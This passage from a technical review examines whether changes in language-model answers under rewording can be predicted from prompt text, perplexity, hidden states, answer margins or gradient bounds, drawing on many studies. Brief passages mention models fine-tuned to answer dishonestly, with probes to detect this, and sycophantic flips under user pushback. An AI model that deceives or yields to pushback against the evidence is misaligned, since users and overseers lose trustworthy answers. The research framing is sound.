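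Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, found a similar lack of pattern with different templates. They tested 21 models on four classification datasets, using templates with four parts: the wording that introduces the text, the wording that introduces the answer, the separator between these two, and the separator between solved examples. For SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative, the parts combine into 216 templates. They hoped to discard parts that consistently did badly but found none, and parts that looked poor on their own sometimes combined into the best template.

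Suppose a model's accuracy with colons as separators is 80% for lower-case descriptors and 60% for capitals, while with dashes it is 60% for lower case and 80% for capitals. Both separators average 70%, and so do both kinds of lettering. Comparing these averages one feature at a time would show no effect, although changing either feature alone always moves accuracy by 20 points. To predict the effect of an edit, a tester would need to know how it interacts with everything else in the prompt, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of features.

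### Counting changed answers

Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, measured how many answers changed, as well as accuracy. They gave GPT-3.5 eleven tasks, including judging grammar, detecting sarcasm and solving arithmetic problems, and collected 11,000 answers per prompt variation. Adding a single space at the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 answers, or about 5%, while overall accuracy fell only from 79% to 78%. Rephrasing the question as a command changed more than 900. Asking for a particular output format, such as JSON or XML, changed at least 10% of the answers compared with specifying no format.

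Some of these changes are probably noise, because Salinas and Morstatter relied on temperature zero, which does not guarantee repeatable answers. Noise could explain a good part of the 5%, but it is less likely to explain the larger effects of output formats.

Those effects also depend heavily on the task. When the prompt asked for comma-separated values instead of a Python list, accuracy on BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages, fell from 78% to 39%. On film reviews, the same request raised accuracy from 92% to 94%, the best result of any variation. Testing the format only on film reviews would therefore have missed the drop on BoolQ.

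Salinas and Morstatter ran the same JSON prompt with and without an OpenAI setting that forces the output to be valid JSON. Accuracy on the arithmetic problems was 80% without the setting and 20% with it. Because the prompt's wording did not change, analyzing it could not have predicted this drop.

### Some kinds of change do more damage

Wording is not useless as a guide, because some kinds of change alter more answers than others. Lacalamita (2026), in *PARSE*, a master's thesis, compares grammatical changes, typing errors and dialects. One of its tasks uses 1,411 privacy scenarios from education, such as whether a student's classmates may share the student's attendance record with the university librarian. The models rated each scenario on a five-point scale from strongly unacceptable to strongly acceptable. These are some of the results for GPT-4o-mini:

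| Change to the prompt | Ratings changed | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out "is" or "are" | 11% | +0.06 |
| Doubled letters | 12% | +0.02 |
| Swapped letters | 15% | −0.01 |
| Deleted letters | 28% | −0.21 |
| Irregular spacing | 43% | −0.40 |
| Indian English | 31% | +0.23 |
| African American Vernacular English | 42% | −0.67 |
| Gen Z slang | 48% | −0.51 |

Depending on the variant, grammatical changes altered 7 to 13% of GPT-4o-mini's ratings, typing errors 12 to 43%, and dialects 31 to 68%. The 68% came from a variant that combined slang with typing errors. Most of the typing errors and dialects led the model to rate the same sharing of information as less acceptable, and they mostly had the same effect on Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-7B. Indian English was an exception, raising the average rating for two of the models and lowering it for DeepSeek-7B.

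The dialect results need some caution because GPT-4o-mini wrote the dialect versions, and its slang turned "university librarian" into "book guru", which a reader could take to mean someone else. The small effects of grammar may also be partly noise. Lacalamita measured variation between repeated runs on a second task, film recommendation, but not on the privacy ratings. In the film task, grammatical changes moved the average rating of the recommended films about as much as repeating the prompt did. For Llama 3.2, irregular spacing moved it about 26 times as much.

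Lacalamita suggests that the more of the text changes, the more the output shifts. This rule fits the broad ranking of grammar, typing errors and dialects, but it fits less well within the typing errors. Doubled letters and irregular spacing both affected about 15% of the words, yet one changed 12% of the ratings and the other 43%. Salinas and Morstatter also changed hundreds of answers by adding a single space.

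### Is there statistical structure?

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, argue that sensitivity has a statistical structure that researchers can find in the words of a prompt. They took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, creative writing and calculation, and had one model write ten variants of each. A second model, Qwen-Plus, answered all 132,000 prompts, and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100. For each instruction, Xie and colleagues computed the average of the eleven scores and their standard deviation. Instructions with higher averages had more stable scores, and a straight line relating the two accounted for 70% of the variation:

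$$\text{average score} = 93.6 - 1.08 \times \text{standard deviation}$$

Some of what Xie and colleagues call a scaling law is arithmetic. Scores near the top of the scale can vary a lot only by falling, which lowers the average. If five of the eleven answers score 93 and six score 83, the average is about 5.5 points below 93 and the standard deviation is about 5.0. The ratio of the two is almost exactly the slope they found. The scoring may also exaggerate the variation, because the judge saw all eleven answers together and was told to give different scores even for subtle differences. Some variants deliberately made the request vaguer, so not all of them kept its meaning. A tester also has to run the variants to learn the average score, so the line can't predict anything from the wording alone.

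Xie and colleagues' analysis of vocabulary comes closer to a prediction. Instructions with high and stable scores contained more specialised terms, such as "algorithm" and "protocol", and more explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast". This could simply reflect the subject, since instructions containing "algorithm" are often about programming, so they had a program add such terms and directions to prompts in six kinds of task. The standard deviation of the judge's scores fell in all six, by 23% to 53%. The average score rose in four but fell 8% in creative writing and 2% in health questions.

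This is good evidence that specific prompts give more consistent results, but part of the gain comes from asking for something narrower. In one example, the original prompt asks for a Python function that sorts a list, and the improved version names a sorting method. A developer who doesn't mind which method the model uses can make that change, but a tester can't make it for users who type the vaguer request. The results are also judges' scores for quality, so they don't show how often an answer flipped.

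### Do people shift in the same way?

Survey researchers have long known that people's answers also depend on how a question is worded. If the same rewordings affected people and models, a tester could use human judgement to predict which ones were likely to change a model's answer. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) at the University of Bamberg tested whether the same rewordings affect both, using five open models and paid annotators.

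Before running the models, Li and colleagues divided their rewordings into two groups. They expected people to be largely unaffected by the "neutral" group, which included synonyms, typing errors, and changes to capitals, punctuation and label order. They expected more effect from the "sensitive" group, which included new labels, added definitions, requests for an explanation and emotional appeals. Five models then rated offensiveness and politeness and identified irony and emotion, answering every item 100 times under each wording. Li and colleagues measured how far each rewording moved the distribution of answers from the one under the original wording. The sensitive group caused the larger average shift for all five models on all four tasks.

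This prediction from wording was made in advance and succeeded, but only for averages. Its success was also partly guaranteed, because a prompt that replaces the set of allowed labels changes the question. Label order had a large effect despite being in the "neutral" group, and emotional appeals had little effect despite being in the "sensitive" group.

The human part of the study covered offensiveness and emotion, with nine rewordings of each task. Ten annotators judged each item under each wording, and nobody saw more than one wording of the same task. Eight of the 18 rewordings significantly shifted the annotators' answers, where chance would produce about one. Most of these eight changed the labels, added definitions or asked for a confidence score, and the eight were largely the rewordings that changed the models' answers most. The main exception was a request to be careful, which shifted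 people's emotion labels but had little effect on the models.

Li and colleagues conclude that typing errors and reversed labels affect people less than they affect models. The tests support a more limited claim, since reversing the labels significantly shifted people's offensiveness ratings and misspelling labels shifted their emotion labels. The human and model shifts are hard to compare in size, because the human distributions come from ten answers and the models' from 100, which makes the human ones much noisier. On average, people's distributions moved further than the models' (0.32 against 0.22, where 0 means no difference), but the human figure was nearly the same for every rewording, which suggests that much of it was noise.

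The tasks were also subjective. "The dog ran towards me" could express joy or fear, so a person or model that changes its answer isn't necessarily making a mistake. Human judgement therefore seems a reasonable first way to find rewordings that change how people understand a task, but it can miss changes that look trivial but still alter a model's answer, such as reordering the labels.

### From a kind of change to an item

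Even an accurate average for a kind of change does not identify the items that will flip. Let $f_{ik}$ be the probability that change $k$ flips item $i$. Studies that compare kinds of change estimate the average over $n$ items:

$$\bar f_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_{ik}$$

An average flip rate of 10% could mean that every item has a 10% chance of flipping, or that a tenth of the items always flip and the rest never do. The second case is closer to the truth for a model that gives nearly the same answer on every run, so the tester needs to know which items flip.

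Irregular spacing changed 43% of GPT-4o-mini's privacy ratings, but a tester who knows only this figure has to make the same forecast for all 1,411 scenarios. Predicting no change would miss about 605 changed ratings, and predicting a change everywhere would be wrong for about 806 unchanged ones. The average shift can be just as uninformative about direction. Swapped letters changed 15% of the ratings but barely moved the average, so the rises and falls must have nearly cancelled out. Researchers also rank kinds of change using theory, by approximating how a model's scores respond to small shifts in its input, but these rankings don't show which individual answers will change either.

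A tester could record a separate rate for each combination of task, edit and subject. These narrower categories would help up to a point, but each would contain fewer past cases. A rate from one combination also may not hold for another, since Sclar and colleagues and Voronov and colleagues found that the effect of an edit depends on the rest of the prompt.

A description of the edit also leaves out the item's margin. When Salinas and Morstatter added the same space to every prompt, about 19 in 20 answers stayed the same. Prompts that look equally ordinary to a reader can have very different margins.

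## Predicting flips from signals inside the model

The numbers a model computes while reading a prompt might show how close the model is to changing its answer, which the prompt's text does not. Anyone who runs an open model can record the probability it gave to each token of the prompt, its hidden states, and its scores for the possible answers. Researchers have tested all of these as predictors, and some have asked the model which prompts would work.

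Some of these signals, such as the perplexity or hidden state of a new wording, are available only after the model has processed that wording. If the answer is a single token, the same run also produces the answer, so the signal comes too late to help. For long answers, it could still avoid the need to generate and grade the text. The margin under the old wording is available before the model processes the new one.

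### How expected the prompt is

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a prompt of $L$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$, it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) hypothesized in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* that prompts with lower perplexity work better. They reasoned that a model handles a request better if its training data contained many similar phrases. Only 9 of their 108 prompts for one task appeared word for word in the training data, so they could not count such phrases directly and used perplexity as a stand-in.

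To test the idea, they expanded a few handwritten prompts per task into about a hundred or more, using GPT-3 to paraphrase them and a translation model to turn them into other languages and back. They averaged each prompt's perplexity over 1,000 inputs and correlated that average with the prompt's accuracy. They also tried SPELL, a method that picks the prompts with the lowest perplexity and needs no correct answers. These are the results for the largest OPT model, from Meta, and for Bloom, an open multilingual model. The last two columns compare the three lowest-perplexity prompts with the handwritten ones.

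| Task | Correlation, OPT | Correlation, Bloom | Accuracy change, OPT (points) | Accuracy change, Bloom (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | −0.77 | −0.44 | +6.5 | −12.5 |
| DBpedia (topics) | −0.51 | −0.35 | −5.7 | +1.0 |
| Emotion | −0.30 | −0.48 | −1.1 | +3.6 |
| Newspop (news topics) | −0.20 | −0.59 | +10.2 | +10.0 |
| CoLA (grammar) | −0.04 | −0.25 | +3.1 | +3.6 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | +0.14 | −0.08 | +1.4 | +2.5 |
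| Offensive tweets | +0.18 | −0.20 | −2.3 | +7.8 |

Most of the correlations between perplexity and accuracy are negative, as hypothesized, but only a few are strong. SPELL improved accuracy by an average of 1.8 points with OPT and 2.3 with Bloom, a decent gain for a method that needs no labelled data. But it is not dependable for any one task. On AG News it lowered Bloom's accuracy by 12.5 points, even though perplexity and accuracy were negatively correlated there.

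The correlations were more consistent when the models translated single words, at −0.44 to −0.48 for OPT in nine languages. Part of the correlation came from quotation marks, because prompts that put them around the words had lower perplexity and also worked better. Among those prompts alone, the correlations weakened to between −0.28 and −0.38.

Perplexity also seems to miss much of what makes a prompt suit a particular model. OPT and Bloom shared about seven of their ten lowest-perplexity prompts, but only about three of their ten most accurate ones.

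Later results have been less favourable. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) replaced the words in a set of logic problems with nonsense while keeping the logic intact. Perplexity roughly tripled, but performance changed too inconsistently for perplexity to predict it reliably. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), rephrasing a set of school science questions turned 102 of a small model's wrong answers into right ones and 149 right answers into wrong ones. In Spanish, the counts were 126 and 124. The paper attributes the net loss of 47 right answers in English to how familiar the original phrasing was. Even if that is correct, it doesn't explain why those particular 251 answers changed.

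### Comparing wordings of the same request

Gonen and colleagues averaged over 1,000 inputs, so their results concern templates. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested predictors on individual requests. Its benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval, starts from a small set of varied chatbot requests. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each, and the researchers checked and edited them by hand. Seven models answered all eleven wordings: ChatGPT, three sizes of Llama-2, two of Gemma, and Mistral-7B. GPT-4 Turbo then estimated the probability that each response was better than one it had written itself.

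Llama-2-70B scored 29% on average. It would have scored 55% with only the best wording of every request and 9% with only the worst. This 46-point gap would have been 16 points if the researchers had tried two wordings per request instead of eleven. They also appear to have scored only one response per prompt, so some of the gap is probably due to chance.

The gap would matter less if a tester could tell the good wordings from the bad ones in advance. Cao and colleagues first tested whether perplexity could predict this by correlating it with the scores of the eleven wordings of each request. For the Llama models, about 45% of these correlations were weaker than 0.3, and positive and negative correlations were almost equally common.

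That differs somewhat from what chance alone would produce. With eleven pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers, about 63% of correlations would be weaker than 0.3. Perplexity may therefore have some connection with quality within a request, but the direction varies from one request to the next, so a tester can't use the connection without knowing its direction. A related measure, based only on the least expected tokens in the prompt, showed weak correlations that were not statistically significant.

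They next trained a probe, a small neural network that reads a hidden state and produces a score $r$. For two paraphrases with hidden states $h_1$ and $h_2$, the probe's estimate of the probability that the first will get the better response is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(h_1) - r(h_2))}}$$

A probe trained on Llama-2-7B's hidden states had an accuracy close to 50%, the rate of random guessing, when tested on new wordings of familiar requests and on entirely new requests. This is only moderate evidence that the hidden states lack the information, because the training set was small and no probe could have predicted the outcome where chance determined which of two similar responses scored higher.

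Asking the models directly worked no better. Cao and colleagues showed each model two paraphrases, in both orders, and asked which would help it give the better response. Across all pairs, the three Llama models and ChatGPT were right between 49.8% and 53.0% of the time. On pairs made up of the best and worst wordings of a request, Llama-2-70B was right 58.9% of the time and the other three between 49.7% and 51.0%. Luck should matter less in these pairs because their scores differ the most, so the poor results on them are stronger evidence than the probe's.

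The researchers also found that different models rarely share the same worst wording. They had more success combining a model's predictions over several paraphrases, which avoids having to choose one.

### Predicting correct answers instead of flips

PromptSET, a dataset from Razavi and colleagues, provides much more training data for a predictor. It contains 11,469 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Each question comes with nine variations. LLaMA 3.1 and Mistral-NeMo answered every wording, and the task is to predict from the wording whether the model's answer will be correct.

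On TriviaQA, the most accurate predictor was BERT, an older language model that the researchers trained as a classifier. It was right about 66% of the time. Whether that is good depends on how often the models answer correctly. The paper's main results do not give this share, but three reported figures determine it: the predictor's accuracy $A$, its recall $R$ (the share of correct answers that it predicted) and its precision $P$ (the share of its predicted successes that were real). If $\pi$ is the share of prompts that the model answers correctly, the predictor's errors consist of missed successes, $\pi(1-R)$, and false alarms, $\pi R(1/P - 1)$. Setting their sum equal to $1 - A$ gives

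$$\pi = \frac{1 - A}{1 + R/P - 2R}$$

For the best predictor on HotpotQA, $A = 0.710$, $R = 0.594$ and $P = 0.217$, so $\pi$ is about 0.11.

| Dataset | Prompts answered correctly | Accuracy of always predicting failure | Best reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 45% to 48% | 52% to 55% | 66% |
| HotpotQA | 11% | 89% | 71% |

On HotpotQA, always predicting failure would beat every method in the paper. The best of them, BERT-PE, comes from research on predicting how well a search engine will handle a query. It still has some predictive value, since 22% of the prompts it picks as answerable really are, twice the base rate. BERT's figures for HotpotQA probably contain an error, because they imply that the models answered about 48% of the prompts correctly, which doesn't fit the other results.

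Razavi and colleagues also asked language models to predict whether a prompt would get a correct answer. In one TriviaQA comparison, LLaMA predicted success for about 97% of prompts. It was right 46% of the time, against a base rate of 45%, so its predictions were almost uninformative.

Even the 66% on TriviaQA may have little to do with the wording. When a model answered the original question correctly, it usually answered most of the variations correctly too. A classifier that had learned only which subjects are easy would do fairly well, but it would make the same forecast for all ten wordings of a question and never predict a flip. The paired comparisons by Cao and colleagues control for question difficulty, because both wordings ask the same thing, and the predictors did little better than guessing on them.

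The wording itself did have one effect in PromptSET, where the models were more often correct on variations that closely resembled the original question. Razavi and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen the originals in training. If so, the pattern would be less useful for real users' requests, which have no well-known original.

### Recognising a format without knowing its effect

Hidden states have predicted flips poorly, but they contain clear information about a prompt's format. Sclar and colleagues took 1,000 items from each of 31 tasks, put every item into ten formats, and recorded the last hidden state that LLaMA-2-7B produced before it began to answer. They compressed each state from 4,096 numbers to 100 and trained a classifier to identify the format. It was right at least 98% of the time on every task, where guessing would give 10%. Even so, Sclar and colleagues found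 the format's effect on accuracy hard to predict.

The two findings are compatible because a format can move the hidden state a long way without changing the answer. At the last layer, each answer's score is, apart from some rescaling, a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state $h$. The margin between answers $a$ and $b$ is $(w_a - w_b) \cdot h$, where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the two sets of weights. If a format adds $d$ to the hidden state, the margin changes by $(w_a - w_b) \cdot d$.

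Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the second is the margin. Changing the format adds 10 to the first number and subtracts 0.5 from the second, so only answers with a margin below 0.5 change. A classifier can easily recognise the new format from the first number, but that number doesn't affect the answer. To predict which answers will change, a tester needs to know each item's margin and the small shift in the second number. Recognising the format provides neither, and the tester can already see the format in the text.

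Sclar and colleagues reduced each hidden state to two numbers and found that tasks whose formats were easier to tell apart by those numbers tended to have a larger spread in accuracy. The correlation was 0.42 with one solved example in the prompt and 0.56 with five, accounting for 18% and 31% of the variation in spread. A tester could use this to find tasks where format matters, but not to identify which format does badly.

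Probes can also fail by learning the wording instead of its meaning. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) examined models trained to give false answers. A single direction in the hidden states separated honest from dishonest behaviour almost perfectly on questions with their original wording, but the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe for predicting flips would also have to work on wordings it had not seen.

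### Low confidence as a warning sign

The margin is the most promising signal, since it appears directly in the condition for a flip. *ProSA* provides early evidence from three open models, which answered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA under 12 templates. For each question, it averaged the probability of the model's top answer across the templates. This average was highest for questions where the model's answers agreed across templates, and it fell as they disagreed more.

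However, that correlation was measured after the fact. The confidence is averaged over the same 12 templates that define the disagreement, so a tester would have to run all of them to calculate it, and would then already know which answers had changed.

Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, also connect sensitivity with close scores. They altered parts of the input text and counted how often the answer differed from the most common one. Answers changed more often when they were sampled than when the most likely token was always chosen. The researchers infer from this that the labels had similar probabilities on the sensitive items. But sampling can change the answer even when the input stays the same, and their measure counts those changes as sensitivity. Their alterations also didn't have to preserve the input's meaning.

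*Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* used the margin under a base prompt, as one would in a real forecast. The model, MedGemma 4B, judged whether a patient's records supported a doctor's instruction. Stable answers had high margins, and the margins became lower and more variable as flips became more frequent. The researchers conclude that uncertainty alone does not fully predict sensitivity. They also warn that a well-calibrated model, one whose answers are right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, can still be fragile. Calibration under one prompt does not measure whether the answers would change if the prompt were reworded.

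### How many flips a small margin catches

The most direct test comes from Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*. They used a version of MedGemma 4B that answers yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether there is fluid around the lungs. From a single run on the original question, they computed the entropy of the answer,

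$$H = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of "yes". Entropy is highest when $p$ is 0.5 and falls as the margin grows in either direction, so with two possible answers it ranks items exactly as the margin does.

The main test set had 861 questions with about five paraphrases each. At least one paraphrase changed the answer to 114 of them, or 13%. Entropy predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.82. The result was nearly the same on a second set of X-rays, for five separately trained versions of the model, and for a model with a different design. It also held when Sadanandan and Behzadan removed paraphrases that reversed the question or changed its meaning, which left 104 flips.

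If the model answers only the 80% of questions with the lowest entropy, the flip rate among them falls from 12.1% to 5.7%, and the error rate from 8.6% to 3.3%. For a hospital that can send the remaining questions to a radiologist, that is a useful gain. As a prediction of individual flips, it is less impressive. The numbers work out roughly as follows:

| | Flipped | Stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
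| Held back (highest entropy) | 65 | 107 | 172 |
| Answered | 39 | 650 | 689 |
| Total | 104 | 757 | 861 |

The screen catches about 62% of the flips, but most of its warnings are false alarms. A stricter threshold misses fewer flips but leaves the model few questions to answer. In one test, the flip rate fell to 1.6% when the model answered only 21% of the questions.

The setting was also favourable because the researchers had trained the model specifically to give consistent answers. Before that training, its answers changed on 74% of the questions, so holding back a fifth of the answers could not have removed most of the flips. Both designs they tested are small models that read X-rays, and a language model wrote the paraphrases. No comparable test seems to exist for a frontier model answering open-ended questions.

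A margin measured under the old wording also gives the same forecast for every rewording, however good the data. It can show that a question is fragile, but not which of five paraphrases will change the answer.

### Confident answers that flip

How well the margin predicts flips depends on how far the scores shift. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) examines changes in numerical precision, which typically move each score by about 0.026. Shifts this small can flip an answer only if it was almost tied with another, so the margin predicts these flips well.

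Rewordings can cause far larger shifts. In a case from *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model answered "yes" to "Is there pleural effusion?" with a margin of 8.75 (a probability of 99.98%), too high for any sensible threshold to mark the answer as doubtful. When the question became "Is pleural fluid present?", the margin dropped to −0.625 and the answer changed to "no".

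Any one confident answer may be unlikely to flip, but a test set with many confident answers can still have many flips. Suppose rewording shifts each item's margin by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. An item with a margin of 1 then has a 31% chance of flipping, and an item with a margin of 4 has a 2.3% chance. If a test set contains 100 items with a margin of 1 and 1,000 with a margin of 4, about 31 of the low-margin items and 23 of the high-margin ones will flip. Checking only the low-margin items would miss over 40% of the flips.

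Something similar happens when users dispute an answer. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven frontier models with about 760,000 controlled replays, comparing the models' replies with and without a line of user pushback. Flips were several times more common near a model's decision boundary. Even so, in the most affected cases, items the model was certain about accounted for about half of the total effect. Pushback differs from paraphrasing, but the result shows that low confidence can identify the most fragile items and still miss many flips, even in frontier models.

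### Estimating the shift

The missing half of the forecast is the shift, and some kinds of prompt change shift margins in a regular way. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, added unrelated passages to yes-or-no questions about pictures and measured the margin of "yes" over "no" before and after. A straight line fitted the results well. For one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and one set of questions it was approximately

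$$m_{\text{after}} = 0.55\, m_{\text{before}} - 1.05$$

and accounted for 90% of the variation. A "yes" with a margin of 1.5 would end up at about −0.2 and become "no", while a "yes" with a margin of 3 would survive. The line predicts that no answer will change from "no" to "yes". Unlike the margin alone, then, it predicts the direction of the flips as well as which items are at risk.

*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) reports a related result for learned prefixes, which are strings of numbers that researchers train to push a model towards a chosen answer. Using the original margin and answer improved forecasts of the new margins for all three language models.

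These forecasts depend on earlier measurements of the same kind of change on the same model. A small addition to the prompt can make those measurements useless. When Wang and colleagues introduced the unrelated passage with a sentence calling it "possibly related to the image", the share of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers that changed on one benchmark rose from 4% to 42%. For a planned change of template, a tester could run the new version on a few hundred items, fit a line, and use it to predict the rest. Ordinary rewordings may not shift margins as regularly as added text does, and users' rewordings all differ, so there would be no single line to fit.

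### When the provider hides the scores

Many commercial providers return only text, so a tester can't calculate a margin. Asking the model how confident it is does not seem to be a good substitute. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), vision-language models answered questions about spatial and physical reasoning, stated their confidence, and answered again after receiving messages meant to influence them. Many answers changed, but no model's average stated confidence moved by more than 0.08 in any condition. Gemini 3.8 Flash began one condition with an average of 0.98, which leaves little room for stated confidence to distinguish the answers that are likely to change.

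Repeating the question is a better substitute, though an incomplete one. If a model samples its answers at temperature 1, the share of runs that give each answer estimates its probability, and a nearly even split means the margin is small. Large margins are harder to tell apart. With a margin of 5 between two possible answers, twenty runs will all agree about 87% of the time, and with a margin of 9 they will almost always agree. A tester would usually see twenty identical answers in either case, but a rewording that reduces the margin by 6 would flip the answer only in the first.

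## What theories of the mechanism explain and what they cannot predict

A theory of how models process prompts might predict how far a new wording will shift the scores, which the margin doesn't show. Researchers have proposed several explanations, most of them in 2026, for why wording affects a model's answer. Each is judged here by whether a tester could use it to predict a flip.

### A ceiling on how far an answer can move

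Liu and Chu's *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* gives the most explicit mathematical account. It treats the model as a smooth function from a hidden state $h$ to the log probability of a token $y$. The hidden state is $h_0$ under the old prompt and $h_1$ under the new one, so the shift between them is $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$.

The gradient $g$ is a list with one number for each entry of the hidden state. Each number gives the rate at which the log probability changes as that entry increases. If the shift is small, the separate effects simply add up:

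$$\log p(y \mid h_1) - \log p(y \mid h_0) \approx \sum_i g_i\,\Delta h_i = g \cdot \Delta h$$

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function with a straight line that touches it at $h_0$. The error is negligible for tiny shifts but can be large for big ones.

The product $g \cdot \Delta h$ equals $\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\Delta h\rVert\cos\theta$, where the double bars denote length and $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the shift. A cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so

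$$\left|\log p(y \mid h_1) - \log p(y \mid h_0)\right| \lesssim \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\Delta h\rVert$$

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the change. It is small if the log probability barely changes with the hidden state, or if the two prompts produce nearly the same hidden state.

Liu and Chu measured both factors at every layer of 11 open models, using 12 templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. In Llama3.2-3B, the gradient shrank towards the later layers, but the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 to about 70. The ceiling rose across the layers in every model and dataset. For comparison, they trained an image classifier, which moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models push equivalent inputs apart instead of clustering them, and that this is why answers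 depend on wording.

The comparison with images is weaker than it looks. Every list of numbers from the classifier was rescaled to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2. A distance of 70 means that the language models' lists were not rescaled in the same way. Hidden states usually get longer from layer to layer, which increases the distance between two prompts even if the angle between them stays the same. The ceiling on the change in log probability avoids this problem, because stretching the hidden states shrinks the gradient by the same factor. But the actual change between two prompts is the same at every layer, so a ceiling that rises through the layers is getting looser and does not show that the answers are moving apart.

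A second experiment provides causal evidence. While the model processed one prompt, the researchers replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from an equivalent prompt, which forces the shift at that layer to zero. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer normally differed by 2.49 between equivalent prompts, a factor of about 12 in probability. The difference fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 at the halfway point, and to 0.73, a factor of about 2, at three quarters. Every model and dataset followed the same pattern.

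The hidden state carries much of the effect of wording, but part of this result is guaranteed. The final scores depend only on the last hidden state, so copying that state would make the outputs identical, and copying at a layer near the end should leave little difference. The remaining 0.73 presumably comes from the other tokens' hidden states, which the later layers still use.

In most comparisons, typing errors shifted the hidden state the most, followed by altered spacing, capitals or punctuation, and then by synonyms. Liu and Chu attribute this ranking to the tokenizer, since typing errors disrupt the tokens most and paraphrases leave most of them intact. Romanou and colleagues' accuracy results for Claude Opus 4.5 fit the ranking. Liu and Chu's main text reports that changes that misalign the tokens by adding, dropping or moving words shift the hidden state more than synonyms do, but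 their appendix reports the opposite.

### What the ceiling leaves open

The same derivation works for the margin, which decides whether an answer flips, with $g$ now standing for the margin's gradient. Suppose a model prefers "yes" to "no" by a margin of 0.4, the gradient has length 0.05, and a rewording shifts the hidden state by 70. The ceiling is $0.05 \times 70 = 3.5$. Since 3.5 is far more than 0.4, a flip is possible, but whether it happens depends on the angle:

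$$m_{\text{new}} \approx 0.4 + 3.5\cos\theta$$

| Angle between gradient and shift | Change in margin | New margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | +1.75 | 2.15 | yes |
| 90° | 0 | 0.40 | yes |
| 95° | −0.31 | 0.09 | yes |
| 100° | −0.61 | −0.21 | no |
| 120° | −1.75 | −1.35 | no |

The answer flips once the angle exceeds about 97°. All five rows have the same margin and the same ceiling, so neither number can be used to predict which rows flip. They would be more useful for an item with a margin of 5, which could not flip if the straight-line approximation were accurate.

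A high ceiling doesn't make a large change likely. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.02 in size. A shift of 70 in a random direction would therefore move the margin in this example by about 0.06. Rewordings don't shift hidden states at random, but a higher ceiling didn't always mean larger changes in Liu and Chu's data either. The ceiling was higher for digits, which were not valid answers to the multiple-choice questions, than for the option letters, yet the log probabilities of the digits changed much less.

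The calculation also cannot be done before running the new prompt. The gradient is available from the old prompt, but the shift requires the hidden states of both prompts, and by then the tester can read the new margin directly. Using the typical shift for typing errors instead, the tester could estimate the ceiling in advance, but not the angle between the shift and the gradient.

The ceiling works better as a measure of whole models. Within each model family, it rises with PromptSensiScore, though each family has only two or three members and no model has more than 4 billion parameters.

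Liu and Chu also fitted a regression of the next token's score on the template and the question. In all but the two smallest GPT-2 models, the template explained more of the variation than the question did. A template can do this without changing any answer, for example by raising the scores of all four option letters equally.

### A safety radius around one prompt

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, avoid the need for a second prompt. They start from the final hidden state under the old wording and ask how far it could move before the probabilities of the next token changed by more than a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$. To a first approximation, the answer is at least

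$$\delta = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2\,\lVert w_i - \mu\rVert^2}}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, $w_i$ is the set of weights that turns the hidden state into that token's score, and $\mu$ is the average of these weights in proportion to the probabilities. A larger $\delta$ means that the probabilities can withstand a larger shift.

With only two possible answers, $a$ and $b$, the formula simplifies to

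$$\delta = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{2}\;p(1-p)\,\lVert w_a - w_b\rVert}$$

For yes-or-no questions put to one model, the distance between the two sets of weights is constant, so the radius ranks items exactly as the margin does and gives no additional warning.

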